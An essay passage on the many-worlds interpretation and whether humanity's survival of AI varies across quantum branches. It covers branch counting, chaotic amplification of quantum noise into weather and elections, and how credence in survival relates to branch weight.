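which is smallest when c = m/n. With three successors, two of whom see "up", a credence of 2/3 gives a total error of 0.67. A credence of 1/2 gives 0.75, and a credence of 0.9 gives 0.83. The person knows in advance what every successor will see, so Khawaja argues that they can simply choose the credence with the least error. Any principle that recommends a different credence, such as one of Wallace's axioms, would make their successors less accurate overall.

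The algebra is correct, but the sum treats all successors equally. If you multiply each successor's error by the weight of their branch, the best credence becomes the total weight of "up", which is the Born rule again. Anyone who adds up value over branches must also choose whether to weight them. Khawaja leaves the weights out because they make no difference inside a branch. Pain is no duller in a low-weight branch, and Vaidman himself says that a neutron with a tiny "measure of existence" moves just like any other. Like Price's objection about low-weight victims, this is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks it obvious that weight matters, but it does not show that successors come in whole units that could be counted.

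Khawaja also argues from exchangeability, the principle that credences should depend on how often something happens and not on the order. If the observers in n branches traded places, the number who see "up" would be the same, so each observer should have a credence of 1/n in being in any particular branch. Khawaja compares this to rolling a die. You would normally give a three a probability of 1/6, but if you knew that half of the next ten rolls would be threes, you should raise it to 1/2. A believer in many-worlds knows something similar about the branches. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the rolls are alike in every relevant way, while branches differ in weight, and the dispute is about whether weight is relevant.

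Khawaja has a better answer to the complaint that the number of branches is vague. The chances in the theory of heat may be vague too, since they depend on the universe having begun with very low entropy (roughly, disorder), and "very low" has no exact limit. Physicists use those chances anyway. If the reasonable definitions of a branch put the share with "up" between 40 and 60 percent, an observer's credence could be vague over that range. Another option is to accept whatever is true under every reasonable definition. Khawaja argues that under every one of them, the share of branches does not follow the weights, so the Born rule would be definitely wrong even though no exact credence was definitely right.

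This is a good reply to people who call counting meaningless, but it helps little with survival. The number of branches grows exponentially, so a slight change in the definition could move the share of branches with survivors from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and a credence spread over that range is no use for planning. The rule also counts branches when someone sees the result, but nobody will be alive to see that humanity has died out.

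Indexed Branch-Counting does no better than the older rule over 100 trials. Khawaja presents the conflict with the Born rule as a problem for many-worlds, because if rational people in a branching universe would count branches, they would expect the wrong results. The argument therefore can't support counting the surviving worlds, since anyone who accepts it has a reason to doubt that the other worlds exist.

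### Theories with worlds to count

According to *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026), the branches of many-worlds do not form a collection that observers could count. Some physicists have proposed theories whose worlds could be counted. *On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology* (Hackebill and Poirier, 2026) examines theories of "many interacting worlds", in which a world is a complete arrangement of particles that follows its own path and never splits. These theories have no fundamental wave function. Worlds with similar arrangements push each other apart, and these forces produce interference and other quantum effects.

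When someone measures a particle with weights of 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down", a group of 1,000 similar worlds separates into about 900 with "up" and 100 with "down". An observer who doesn't know which of these worlds they are in, and considers each equally likely, gets the probabilities given by the Born rule. In a theory like this, talk of a "fraction of worlds" can be literally true.

Hackebill and Poirier nevertheless argue that a population of separate worlds would run out. Each measurement divides the population, and nothing replaces the worlds that get a different result. Once the remaining worlds are too far apart to affect one another, quantum effects disappear. In simulations of the two-slit experiment with ten worlds or fewer, the usual interference pattern did not appear. Even if neighboring worlds started out only 10⁻³⁵ meters apart, far less than the width of a proton, about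 103 two-way splits would leave them more than a tenth of a millimeter apart. Many more splits than that have presumably occurred, yet we still observe quantum effects. A theorist could assume enough worlds to keep the shortage from ever being noticeable, but then no experiment could detect the forces that distinguish the theory. The problem goes away if the worlds form a continuum, like the points on a line. Such worlds can't be counted individually, and the share with a given result depends on their density, which equals the squared amplitude.

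Weidner's theory instead keeps branches but removes each one when its weight falls below a threshold that shrinks over time. A heavy branch can divide more times than a light one before its descendants become too small, so it ends up with more surviving descendants. Under the right conditions, a branch with nine times the weight has nine times as many survivors, and counting them gives the Born rule. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed that small branches continue to exist but that interference from larger ones "mangles" the observers in them.

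The conditions for getting the Born rule this way are fairly demanding. In Weidner's simplest model, branches that always divide into parts of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 give the Born rule if the threshold drops to about 37 percent of its previous value at each step. If the parts are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5, no threshold of this kind works. In a later version, the model itself determines the threshold. Vaidman has warned that deleting small branches might make it possible to send signals faster than light, and Weidner agrees that this needs more study. The theory also lacks one of the main attractions of many-worlds, because it changes the Schrödinger equation.

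If one of these theories were right, counting the worlds with survivors would give the same fraction as adding up their weights. "We survive in one world in ten" would then be true as a count of worlds whenever W was 0.10, but the news would be no better or worse than if 0.10 were only a weight.

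## How quickly do quantum events change large-scale history?

If a physicist flips a quantum coin and acts on the result, history immediately divides into two visibly different branches, but few people make decisions that way. Most branching starts with events that nobody notices, such as two air molecules colliding, and the branches are at first the same in every way that people care about. How long they stay that way depends on how fast microscopic differences grow.

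### Colliding molecules

In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) estimate how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty determines which objects hit each other. They treat air, water, a billiards game and a bumper car ride as collections of hard balls with radius r and mass m, which move at an average speed v and travel a distance l between collisions.

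According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a ball can't have both an exact position and an exact momentum. If its sideways position has a spread of a, its sideways momentum has a spread of at least ħ/2a, where ħ is a constant of nature (about 10⁻³⁴ in standard units). The momentum spread makes the position more uncertain as the ball travels. When two balls approach each other, the uncertainty in how squarely they will hit is

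Δb = √2 (a + ħl / 2amv)

A small a makes the second term large, and a large a makes the first term large. The best compromise gives

Δb = 2√(ħl / mv)

A ball that hits slightly off center leaves at a different angle, and the error widens on the way to the next collision. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r. Once the uncertainty is as large as r, the quantum state no longer determines which ball gets hit next. The number of collisions this takes is

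n = log(r/Δb) / log(1 + 2l/r)

| System | Radius (m) | Distance between collisions (m) | Initial uncertainty Δb (m) | Collisions needed, n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.3 |
| Water at body temperature | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.6 |
| Billiards | 0.029 | 1 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 1 | 2 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 25 |

The negative number for air means the formula has broken down. The uncertainty is already 18 times the radius of a molecule before the first collision. Since an air molecule collides about a billion times a second, two branches with the same past will have different patterns of molecular motion almost immediately.

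Billiard balls start with an uncertainty much smaller than a proton, but each collision multiplies it by about 70. If the initial uncertainty were a thousand times smaller, quantum effects would dominate less than two collisions later. The calculation ignores friction, which would probably stop most real shots before the eighth collision.

Quantum uncertainty can grow enough to affect even a moon's motion. *Environment-Induced Decoherence and the Transition From Quantum to Classical* gives the example of Hyperion, a moon of Saturn that moves chaotically on a timescale of little more than a month. If Hyperion were isolated from its environment, its quantum state would eventually spread into a superposition of very different positions. Decoherence prevents anyone from seeing such a superposition, but the moon's motion becomes unpredictable in principle. If many-worlds is true, the different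 motions all occur in separate branches.

### Tossing a coin

Albrecht and Phillips also try to trace the result of a coin toss back to quantum events. The nerve signal that makes a hand flip a coin varies in timing by about a millisecond. Other researchers have argued that this variation comes from ion channels, tiny gates in the nerve cell's surface that open and close as water molecules jostle them. If the jostling is quantum in origin, then the variation in timing is too.

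Suppose that the hand moves upward at 5 meters per second and the flick adds another 5. An error of 1 millisecond in the flick then changes the coin's time in the air by half a millisecond. The catch has a similar error, and together they make the flight time uncertain by √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71 milliseconds. A coin of diameter d that gets a flick of speed v at its edge spins 4v/πd times a second. For a coin 1 centimeter across, this is 637 turns a second, and the uncertainty in the number of turns is

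637 × 0.00071 ≈ 0.45

Albrecht and Phillips round this to half a turn, which swaps heads and tails, so they conclude that the result of a coin flip could depend entirely on quantum events.

These inputs describe an unusual toss, in which a coin smaller than a dime rises about 5 meters and turns over some 1,300 times before landing. For a US quarter that rises about 45 centimeters, with the hand and the flick each supplying 1.5 meters per second, the same formulas give an uncertainty of only 0.06 turns, which would change the result in roughly one toss out of ten. The estimate leaves out differences in how hard the thumb flicks, which would add to the uncertainty. Albrecht and Phillips say they have no doubt neglected significant factors and offer the calculation as a plausibility argument. The calculation supports a quantum contribution to coin tosses better than it supports their wider thesis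 that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin, even in bets on the digits of pi.

### From molecules to gusts of wind

Air contains swirls, or eddies, of many sizes, and the small ones affect the large ones. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, asked whether the random motion of molecules could change the largest eddies. They used a simplified model of turbulence that describes the flow at each scale with a single complex number, where each scale is half the size of the one before. They ran it repeatedly from the same starting state, adding a tiny random force to represent the molecules' motion.

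Without that force, every run came out the same. With it, the runs diverged first in the smallest eddies and then in larger and larger ones. For eddies bigger than about 10 centimeters, the time before the runs had nothing in common at size L was

t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) L^(2/3)

where ε is the rate at which turbulence turns energy of motion into heat, per kilogram of air. The figures that Bandak and colleagues use for the lowest layer of the atmosphere include ε = 0.04 m²/s³. The formula then gives about 2 seconds for eddies of 10 centimeters, under 4 minutes for 100 meters, and 994 seconds, or about 17 minutes, for 1 kilometer.

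The formula doesn't include the strength of the noise because the smallest eddies amplify a disturbance so quickly that weakening it barely changes the total time. The last few steps take up most of that time, since large eddies turn slowly. Bandak and colleagues estimate that even noise far weaker than thermal motion would have the same effect.

The researchers do not know whether real air behaves this way. They needed a simplified model because full simulations of a fluid with heat noise have reached Reynolds numbers (a measure of how turbulent a flow is) of only about 500 in ordinary conditions, while the lower atmosphere has a Reynolds number of about 200 million.

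Heat noise is different from quantum noise. In classical physics, molecules' earlier positions and speeds determine their motion, so a single past would lead to only one pattern of heat motion and one set of gusts. Albrecht and Phillips argue that quantum spread decides which air molecules collide. If so, the heat motion differs from branch to branch within nanoseconds, and Bandak's mechanism can start from those differences. Neither paper simulates the whole chain, but the conclusion barely depends on the strength of the quantum noise.

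### The butterfly effect

Weather systems are about a thousand times larger than the biggest eddies in that model. In a 1972 talk, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) traces the question to a 1969 paper, though people usually connect it with a simple model of chaos that Lorenz published in 1963. In the 1969 paper, nobody can predict the weather beyond a certain time, however small the initial error, whereas in the 1963 model, measuring the starting state more accurately extends predictions without limit.

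Palmer explains the limit with a forecast that is good for seven days. The computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and knows nothing about what happens inside them. Halving the size of the boxes removes some error, but the remaining errors are in smaller features, where they grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter, and the total can never exceed

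7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property.

Quantum differences are among the smallest that could grow into large-scale changes. *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023) considers an even more remote cause, the gravity of a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy. Its pull slightly changes an air molecule's direction, and repeated collisions magnify the change. Once the molecules of the atmosphere are moving differently, it takes only "a couple of weeks" for the difference to affect something as large as a tornado in Texas.

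Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, reply to Palmer that a butterfly can't cause a tornado, because friction between molecules destroys the motion from such a small flap. They distinguish this from the claim that the equations are sensitive to their starting conditions. They may well be right about the butterfly, since a tornado needs far more energy than an insect supplies. But branches only need to differ, and friction turns the flap's motion into heat, which itself changes how the molecules move. The model that Bandak and colleagues used also includes friction, which did not damp out the molecular noise. If real air damps small disturbances more thoroughly than the model does, the objection would apply to quantum noise as well.

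### How long until the weather differs?

Estimates of the limit for predicting day-to-day weather cluster around two weeks. According to *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, forecasts outside the tropics are currently useful for about 10 days. In *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) shrank the errors in the starting conditions of 12 real weather situations to as little as a thousandth of their present size. This extended predictability by only four or five days, and almost all of that gain came from shrinking the errors to a tenth. Riemer puts the limit at 14 days "at best" in idw's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024). In other experiments, differences between nearly identical simulated atmospheres kept growing until day 17 in the midlatitudes and beyond day 20 in the tropics.

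Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit on weather forecasting. Using the AI weather model GraphCast, they worked backward from the known weather of 2020 to find the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecasts. These conditions reduced the average error at ten days by 86 percent compared with ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and some skill remained after 33 days. The same conditions reduced the error of a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 percent, so part of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

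There is another reason to doubt that the atmosphere itself is predictable for a month. Slides from a workshop at ECMWF, the European weather forecasting center, list GraphCast among AI models that lack the butterfly effect and "incorrectly suggest infinite predictability". *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the fault to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions without the errors that grow from them. A version of Pangu-Weather that predicts in 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. In a version with one-hour steps, which leave out less detail, small errors grew quickly and the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

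Vonich and Hakim's result shows that some starting state makes GraphCast follow the real weather for a month, but not that two real atmospheres that differ by a few molecular collisions would stay alike that long. The dispute matters little for history, because branches that divide today will have unrelated weather well before spring whether the limit is two weeks or five. They will still share a climate, so Singapore will be hot in practically all of them.

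### Conception

A man releases tens of millions of sperm or more at a time, and hardly any two carry the same genes. Each sperm gets one chromosome from each of the father's 23 pairs, which allows 2²³, or about 8 million, combinations. Before that, the chromosomes in each pair swap segments (recombination), which makes far more combinations possible.

Quantum noise could change the outcome at both stages. Recombination depends on where molecules meet strands of DNA in a watery cell, and sperm swim through a fluid whose molecules constantly jostle them. Albrecht and Phillips's figures for water suggest that the jostling differs between branches almost at once. It is hard to say how long this noise alone would take to change which sperm arrives first. But once the weather has changed what the parents did that evening, or just when they went to bed, a different sperm would almost certainly fertilize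 the egg.

Sperm take about ten weeks to develop, so if a child is conceived three months after two branches divide, even the father's recombination will have happened separately in each branch. Recombination in a woman's eggs took place before she was born, but which chromosomes an egg keeps is not fully settled until about the time of ovulation, so this can still differ between branches.

Within a few months of a branch point, nearly every newly conceived child is a different person in each branch. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman noted that if chance decides which sperm succeeds, the probability that Hitler, Stalin and Mao would all be born boys was one in eight. This understates how much could have changed, because even a boy from a different sperm would have had different genes from Hitler and perhaps a different character.

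New people take decades to have much influence. Branches that split in 1950 now share almost nobody under 75, and that age group includes nearly everyone who works on AI. Branches that split this afternoon will have the same politicians, engineers and voters for years, except for any who die, and during that time the branches can differ only in what those people do and what happens to them.

### Noise in the brain

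Philosophers of free will have debated whether quantum events affect what people do. Derk Pereboom describes a view on which small quantum variations are "ordered with enough redundancy" that they almost vanish at the level of nerve cells. A decision would then be like a vote among many cells, so one stray cell would make no difference. Engineers protect computer chips from radiation in a similar way, by building three copies of a circuit and using the majority result.

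*Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025) argues that there is no good evidence for treating brains as nearly deterministic. In their view, the determinism of everyday objects is a convenient idealization that physicists adopted, and a person's present state leaves many futures open. They also reject the idea that brains are normally deterministic and only occasionally disturbed by random events. They think what needs explaining is how people do what they intend when physics allows so many alternatives.

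These positions differ on physics but share the view that people mostly do what they intend. A millisecond's variation in a nerve signal won't change a firm commitment such as vegetarianism. It may matter when someone is undecided, or when timing counts, as for a driver who brakes just in time. Even if redundancy removed all quantum noise from the brain, people in different branches would soon meet different weather, accidents and strangers, and would act differently as a result.

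### A dispute about the 2028 election

In 2024, the AI researcher Thomas Kwa and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed about how much quantum events change history within a few years. They considered whether an observer who knew everything about the present, but not how future quantum events would turn out, could name the winner of the 2028 US presidential election with more than 99.9 percent confidence. The observer could not do so if anyone other than the most likely winner wins in branches that hold at least 0.1 percent of the total weight, measured from 2024.

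Kwa thought that radioactive decays would shift nearby particles by a few nanometers, and that chaotic systems would amplify the differences until they affected disasters, pandemics, gaffes, assassinations and the course of candidates' cancers. Kwa supposed that disturbances to the weather double every four days or so. At that rate, a disturbance of one nanometer would grow to 1,000 kilometers in about 200 days, well before an election four years away. The actual growth is probably much faster, because small eddies magnify errors more quickly than large storms do.

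Kwa also offered a calculation which assumes that forecasters expect an even race, with a standard deviation of 76 electoral votes in the margin, and that 90 percent of the variance comes from things the observer could know. The predictable part then has a standard deviation of about 72 votes and the random part about 24. If the predictable part favors one candidate by 72 votes, the random part must swing three standard deviations the other way to change the winner. The probability of this is 0.13 percent, which is only slightly above the 0.1 percent threshold, although Kwa described it as well over.

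Other elections would be closer. The random part would change the winner about 10 percent of the time, averaged over all the leads the predictable part could produce. But in about 30 percent of elections, the predictable lead would be so large that the observer could be more than 99.9 percent sure of the winner. One reader similarly objected that elections are sometimes close but that 2028 in particular might not be. The calculation also assumes that a tenth of the variance is quantum, which Habryka would deny.

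Habryka expected a system as large and complicated as the world to have stable patterns that survive small disturbances. Human forecasters see only the obvious ones, such as economic trends and polls, but the imagined observer would see them all. A reader who agreed compared society to a building site, where nudging a plank in the pile doesn't change the finished house because the workers still put the plank where it belongs or use another. Political loyalties are similarly hard to change, and fuel prices and employment have causes much larger than any quantum event.

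The same reader argued that random changes of mind would cancel out. This is largely correct if the changes are independent. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes out of about six million, and so won the presidency. If one Florida voter in a thousand had switched at random, the margin would typically have moved by only about 150 votes. The effects of a storm are less likely to cancel out, because it affects many neighboring voters in the same way.

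### Rain in Florida

A supporter of Kwa's position used the 2000 US presidential election to show how a storm could change the outcome. Research on US elections had found that each inch of rain above normal lowers turnout by about 0.9 percent, so 2 inches would lower it by 1.8 percent. In Okaloosa County, in Florida's Republican panhandle, Bush got 52,186 votes and Gore got 16,989. Removing 1.8 percent of each would have cut Bush's lead in Florida by 634 votes, enough to make Gore president.

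The calculation takes 1.8 percent of the people who voted, but *The Republicans Should Pray for Rain* (Gomez, Hansford and Krause, 2007) measured turnout as a percentage of the voting-age population. The county had about 171,000 residents, perhaps three quarters of them adults, so turnout would have fallen by about 2,300 votes. If the missing voters had split as the county did, Bush's lead would have shrunk by about 1,140 votes, nearly double the original estimate.

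Rain helps Republicans, so it is a more serious mistake to assume that it keeps both parties' voters at home in equal proportion. According to The Journalist's Resource, Gomez and colleagues found that an extra inch of rain raises the Republican share of the vote by about 2.5 percentage points. At that rate, two inches would have given Bush 5 more points in the county. If Gore had lost as much, Bush's lead there would have grown by several thousand votes, so the storm would probably have made his victory safer.

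Better weather could have changed the result, however. In a simulation quoted by Econlib (2011), Gomez and colleagues removed all rain and snow from each election day, and Gore won Florida and the presidency. When they instead gave every county the heaviest rain and snow it had received on any election day in the study, Richard Nixon won in 1960. The Nixon scenario is hardly realistic because it requires the worst weather everywhere at once, but the Gore scenario requires only a dry day.

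The size of the effect is uncertain. Poliscidata's *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall's Effect on Turnout* describes Alicia Cooperman's reanalysis, which compared the original result with what 73 years of real weather patterns would produce if rain had no effect. Because rain falls on many counties together, the data contain less independent evidence than the number of counties suggests, so the estimate is less precise than it first seemed. Horiuchi and Kang (2018), in *Why the Republican Party should pray for rain this November*, think lower turnout can't explain all of the Republican advantage on rainy election days. They estimate that at least 1 percent of voting-age adults switch from the Democratic candidate to the Republican when it rains. If they are right, rain could decide a close state even if everyone who planned to vote did so.

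### Who was right?

Quantum events can change an election through a politician's death as well as through rain on one day. Annual death rates in Canada are about 0.5 percent at age 55 and 3 percent at 75, or roughly 2 and 12 percent over four years. Many of those deaths come from illnesses that the imagined observer could already detect, but accidents and new mutations would be harder to foresee. Four US presidents have been assassinated. In July 2024, a gunman about 137 meters away hit Donald Trump in the ear, in a wind of 2 to 3 meters per second. A wind of that speed moves a bullet sideways by roughly an inch at that distance, and nobody could have forecast the wind a month earlier.

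Another participant in the dispute assumed at least a 10 percent chance that the 2028 election is close enough for accidents to decide it, and at least a 1 percent chance that different quantum events would then produce a different winner. Together these give at least a 0.1 percent chance that quantum events change the winner, and the participant's own guess was between 1 and 10 percent.

Kwa was probably right, mainly because 0.1 percent is a low threshold. Habryka's stable patterns explain why most votes would be the same in nearly every branch, but to keep the figure below 0.1 percent they would also have to rule out almost every close race, storm, illness and gunshot that could change the winner, which they could do in a landslide. We can only guess how far above 0.1 percent the true figure is, and it is weak evidence about survival, since the outcome of AI may be overdetermined, unlike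 a close election.

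## How far can credence in survival differ from the weight of surviving branches?

A forecaster may have good reasons to give humanity a 10 percent chance of surviving AI even if humanity survives in every branch, or in none. The 10 percent reflects what the forecaster knows, while W, the total weight of the surviving branches, depends on which branches humanity survives in.

Forecasters usually give the opposite figure, P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as a subjective probability. There is no standard way to calculate it, and each person's figure reflects their views on how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard alignment is and how well governments will respond. *Making Sense of P(doom)*, a short online note, distinguishes this credence from the share of quantum timelines in which doom occurs, and treats that share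 as real but inaccessible in practice. Even so, a forecaster who believes in many-worlds and treats weight as a probability must hold beliefs about W that are consistent with their credence in survival.

### Averaging over possible weights

If this forecaster knew W, their credence in survival should equal it, by Lewis's Principal Principle with weight in the role of chance. If they don't know W, they should average over the values it might have. Writing p for the credence in survival,

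p = E[W] = Σ P(W = w) × w

where E stands for the expected value, an average in which each possible value w counts in proportion to the forecaster's credence in it.

Very different opinions can produce the same average. Suppose Ana is certain that W is 0.10. Ben gives 10 percent credence to W being 1 and 90 percent to its being 0. Their credences in survival are

Ana: 1 × 0.10 = 0.10

Ben: (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0) = 0.10

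Ana and Ben should accept the same bets on survival, but they disagree about the other branches. Ana thinks people will survive in some and die out in others, while Ben thinks all the branches will share one fate but nobody knows which. If "we survive in 10 percent of worlds" is a claim about weight, Ana is certain it is true and Ben is certain it is false.

The formula connects p with a forecaster's opinions about W, so we can't use it to work out how close p is to the real W. It does rule out some combinations of opinions. Someone whose credence in survival is 0.10 can give at most 11 percent credence to W being 0.9 or more, because 0.11 × 0.9 is already about 0.10. And anyone who says "we have a 10 percent chance, but we probably survive in most branches" has contradicted themselves, because if they are more than 50 percent confident that W is above 0.5, p must be more than 0.25.

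### How alike are the branches?

Ana and Ben are at opposite ends of a scale, and a correlation can place other forecasters between them. Imagine picking two future branches at random and independently, with each branch's probability of being picked equal to its weight. Let S₁ be 1 if the first branch has survivors and 0 if it doesn't, and define S₂ the same way for the second. If W were known, the probability that both have survivors would be W². A forecaster who doesn't know W has to average, which gives E[W²]. If learning the fate of one branch told the forecaster nothing about the other, the answer would be p². The difference is the covariance of the two results:

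Cov(S₁, S₂) = E[W²] − p² = Var(W)

Var(W) is the variance of W, which measures how widely its possible values are spread around their average. Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single result turns it into a correlation. Since S₁ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), and S₂ has the same variance. Therefore

correlation across branches = Var(W) / (p(1 − p))

For Ana, W has no spread, so the correlation is 0. For Ben,

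Var(W) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09

and p(1 − p) is also 0.09, so the correlation is 1. It can't be higher, because W is never more than 1, so W² is never more than W.

Most people's opinions are less tidy than Ana's or Ben's. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a fraction with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two positive numbers, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β) and its variance is αβ/((α + β)²(α + β + 1)). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the average is 0.10, the variance is 0.09/2 = 0.045, and the correlation is 0.045/0.09 = 0.5. Someone with these opinions would have 62 percent credence that W is below 0.01 and about 8 percent credence that it is above 0.5.

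The correlation also measures how much learning that one branch has survivors should raise the forecaster's credence that another does. Suppose an oracle picked a branch by weight and told the forecaster that it had survivors. The forecaster's credence that a second branch, picked the same way, had survivors should then be E[W²]/p, which equals p plus the correlation times (1 − p). The table compares four sets of opinions, all with p = 0.10.

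| Opinion about W | Correlation | Credence in a second surviving branch, given one |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.10 | 0 | 10% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.50 | 55% |
| 5% that it is 1, 85% that it is 0, 10% that it is 0.5 | 0.72 | 75% |
| 10% that it is 1, 90% that it is 0 | 1 | 100% |

The correlation describes the forecaster, as p does. There is only one true value of W, and it has no spread.

### Digits of pi

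Suppose that humanity will survive only if a certain digit of pi, far beyond any yet computed, is a 7. Nobody has a reason to favor any of the ten possible digits, so the credence in survival should be 0.10. But pi has the same digits in every branch, so W is either 0 or 1. If survival instead depended on a quantum device with ten equally weighted results, only one of which allows survival, W would be exactly 0.10.

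The digit of pi is a settled fact, meaning that it is the same in every branch from now on, whether or not anyone knows it. Past events can be settled too. If a coin landed yesterday and nobody has looked at it, all the branches that divide from today onward share the result. Branches that divided before the toss may have different results if quantum events affected how the coin fell. The result is therefore settled only for branches that divide after the toss, unlike the digit, which is the same in all branches no matter when they divide.

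Albrecht and Phillips defend the thesis that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. They report that Sean Carroll, who worked with Sebens on self-locating uncertainty, proposed bets on the millionth digit of pi as a counterexample at a workshop in January 2011. The digits of pi appear to be random, so a gambler who treats all ten possibilities as equally likely should be able to win money from anyone who doesn't, even though no quantum event affects pi.

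Albrecht and Phillips reply that the result depends on which digits of pi people bet on. Suppose each bet pays the digit minus 4.5. If people choose many places in pi without regard to their digits, the average payoff approaches zero. But someone who knew enough of pi could choose only places where the digit is 1, and the average would be −3.5. The bets are fair only because nobody chooses places that way. People choose with a roulette wheel or with their own nerve cells, and Albrecht and Phillips trace the randomness of both to quantum noise.

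This works for a long series of bets, in which somebody has to keep choosing places, but not for a single bet once someone has named the place. Nothing random remains in that bet, yet a person who can't compute the digit should still have a credence of 0.10 that it is a 7. Albrecht and Phillips's thesis doesn't really cover such a credence. Their paper sets aside a scientist's initial confidence in rival theories, which they regard as a state of mind, and a 2019 talk on their work was limited to "physical randomness" as opposed to "probabilities of belief". A credence about the difficulty of alignment is a probability of belief, so p and W can be far apart even if all physical randomness is quantum.

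Their reply does suggest how settled facts can produce different outcomes in different branches. Suppose that, after the branches have divided, a quantum device chooses which digit of pi to look up. People in different branches then look up different digits, and about a tenth of the branches by weight get a 7, so W is about 0.10 even though every digit is settled. Similarly, whether a given training method produces a safe AI may be a settled fact, while the method a company tries first varies from branch to branch.

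### The program that returns 62

LessWrong members argued about this distinction in the thread *what to read on the informal multi world model*. The original poster asked where talk of easy-alignment and hard-alignment worlds came from, and one participant replied that people should stop talking this way. This critic thought it entirely possible that AI will kill everyone in every branch that descends from the present, and believed that most writers on the site had missed this because they used "worlds" for anything that might happen.

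The critic asked the others to imagine a computer running a ten-minute calculation whose correct answer is 63. The computer branches constantly during those ten minutes, but it doesn't return 62 on some runs and 64 on others. If it returns 62, the programmer probably made a mistake. The mistake was there when the program started, so the computer returns 62 in every branch that descends from that moment. The critic allowed for exceptions, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit of memory, but pointed out that engineers build computers to detect such errors and replace machines that make too many. Humanity's fate might likewise be already determined by a process now under way, and we might be uncertain only because we can't work out the result.

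A second participant objected that "no branches" is an extremely strict condition. Suppose a cosmic ray flips a given bit with probability 10⁻¹², and a calculation fails only if 10 bits flip in each of 20 protected registers. The probability of failure is then 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. If all the world's computers together performed 10²² such calculations a second, they would fail about once in 10²³⁷⁰ years, but branches with the failure would still exist. The Earth is far less protected against noise than a computer is, so this participant was almost certain that humanity survives in some future branches. Those branches might result from ordinary differences, such as in the weather, or require a very unlikely series of cosmic-ray hits.

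The two participants disagreed less than they seemed to. The second agreed that people shouldn't confuse branches with possibilities, and thought that ignorance of the right model outweighs quantum uncertainty about how AI will turn out. The critic's credence in survival was at least 0.01, and the critic said that most of it came from the limits of human prediction. Both could therefore accept that W may be very close to 0 or very close to 1. They disagreed about whether W could be exactly 0, but the difference between 0 and a value very close to it matters little to anyone who cares about branches in proportion to weight. The critic later called the remark about every branch a rhetorical mistake.

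Another participant wrote that a 99 percent chance of annihilation guarantees survivors in 1 percent of worlds. This is true by definition if the 99 percent is a branch weight, and the participant later said that talk of Everett branches concerns objective probability. If the 99 percent is a credence, the claim follows only if the forecaster's correlation is zero, as Ana's is. The critic answered that there is some chance that every branch ends in annihilation, some chance that every branch survives, and some chance that the outcome depends on the branch. The third row of the table above shows an opinion of this kind, with invented numbers.

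The faulty program illustrates well how something can be unknown without varying across branches, but it is weaker evidence that AI is similar. A program's instructions are complete before it runs, and engineers have worked hard to keep noise out of the hardware. The development of AI, however, depends on decisions that people have not yet made, some of which may be close calls. How near W could come to 0 or 1 is disputed, with one figure as low as 2⁻⁷⁵.

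### Which routes to survival are settled?

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways in which humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years. They count near-extinction and a general loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. They aim to estimate P(doom) and don't discuss branches, but each story depends on a different mixture of settled and contingent facts.

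| Survival story | Probably settled | Probably contingent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science is too hard for anyone to build AI that could destroy humanity | Whether such AI is possible | When researchers make particular discoveries |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | How strong the incentives to break a ban are | Elections, accidents and treaties |
| Alignment: powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | How hard it is to produce such goals | Which methods companies try, and how long they spend on them |
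| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | How reliable monitoring can be | Whether an operator or a shutdown switch fails on a given day |

The most important settled fact is about alignment. Cappelen and colleagues argue that almost any goal requires scarce resources, so even AI systems with no interest in humanity would have reasons to compete with it. If that is true of the AI systems people can build, it is true in all the branches. So when people disagree about how hard alignment is, they tend to be disagreeing about whether W is high or low, which gives little reason to think that the branches differ.

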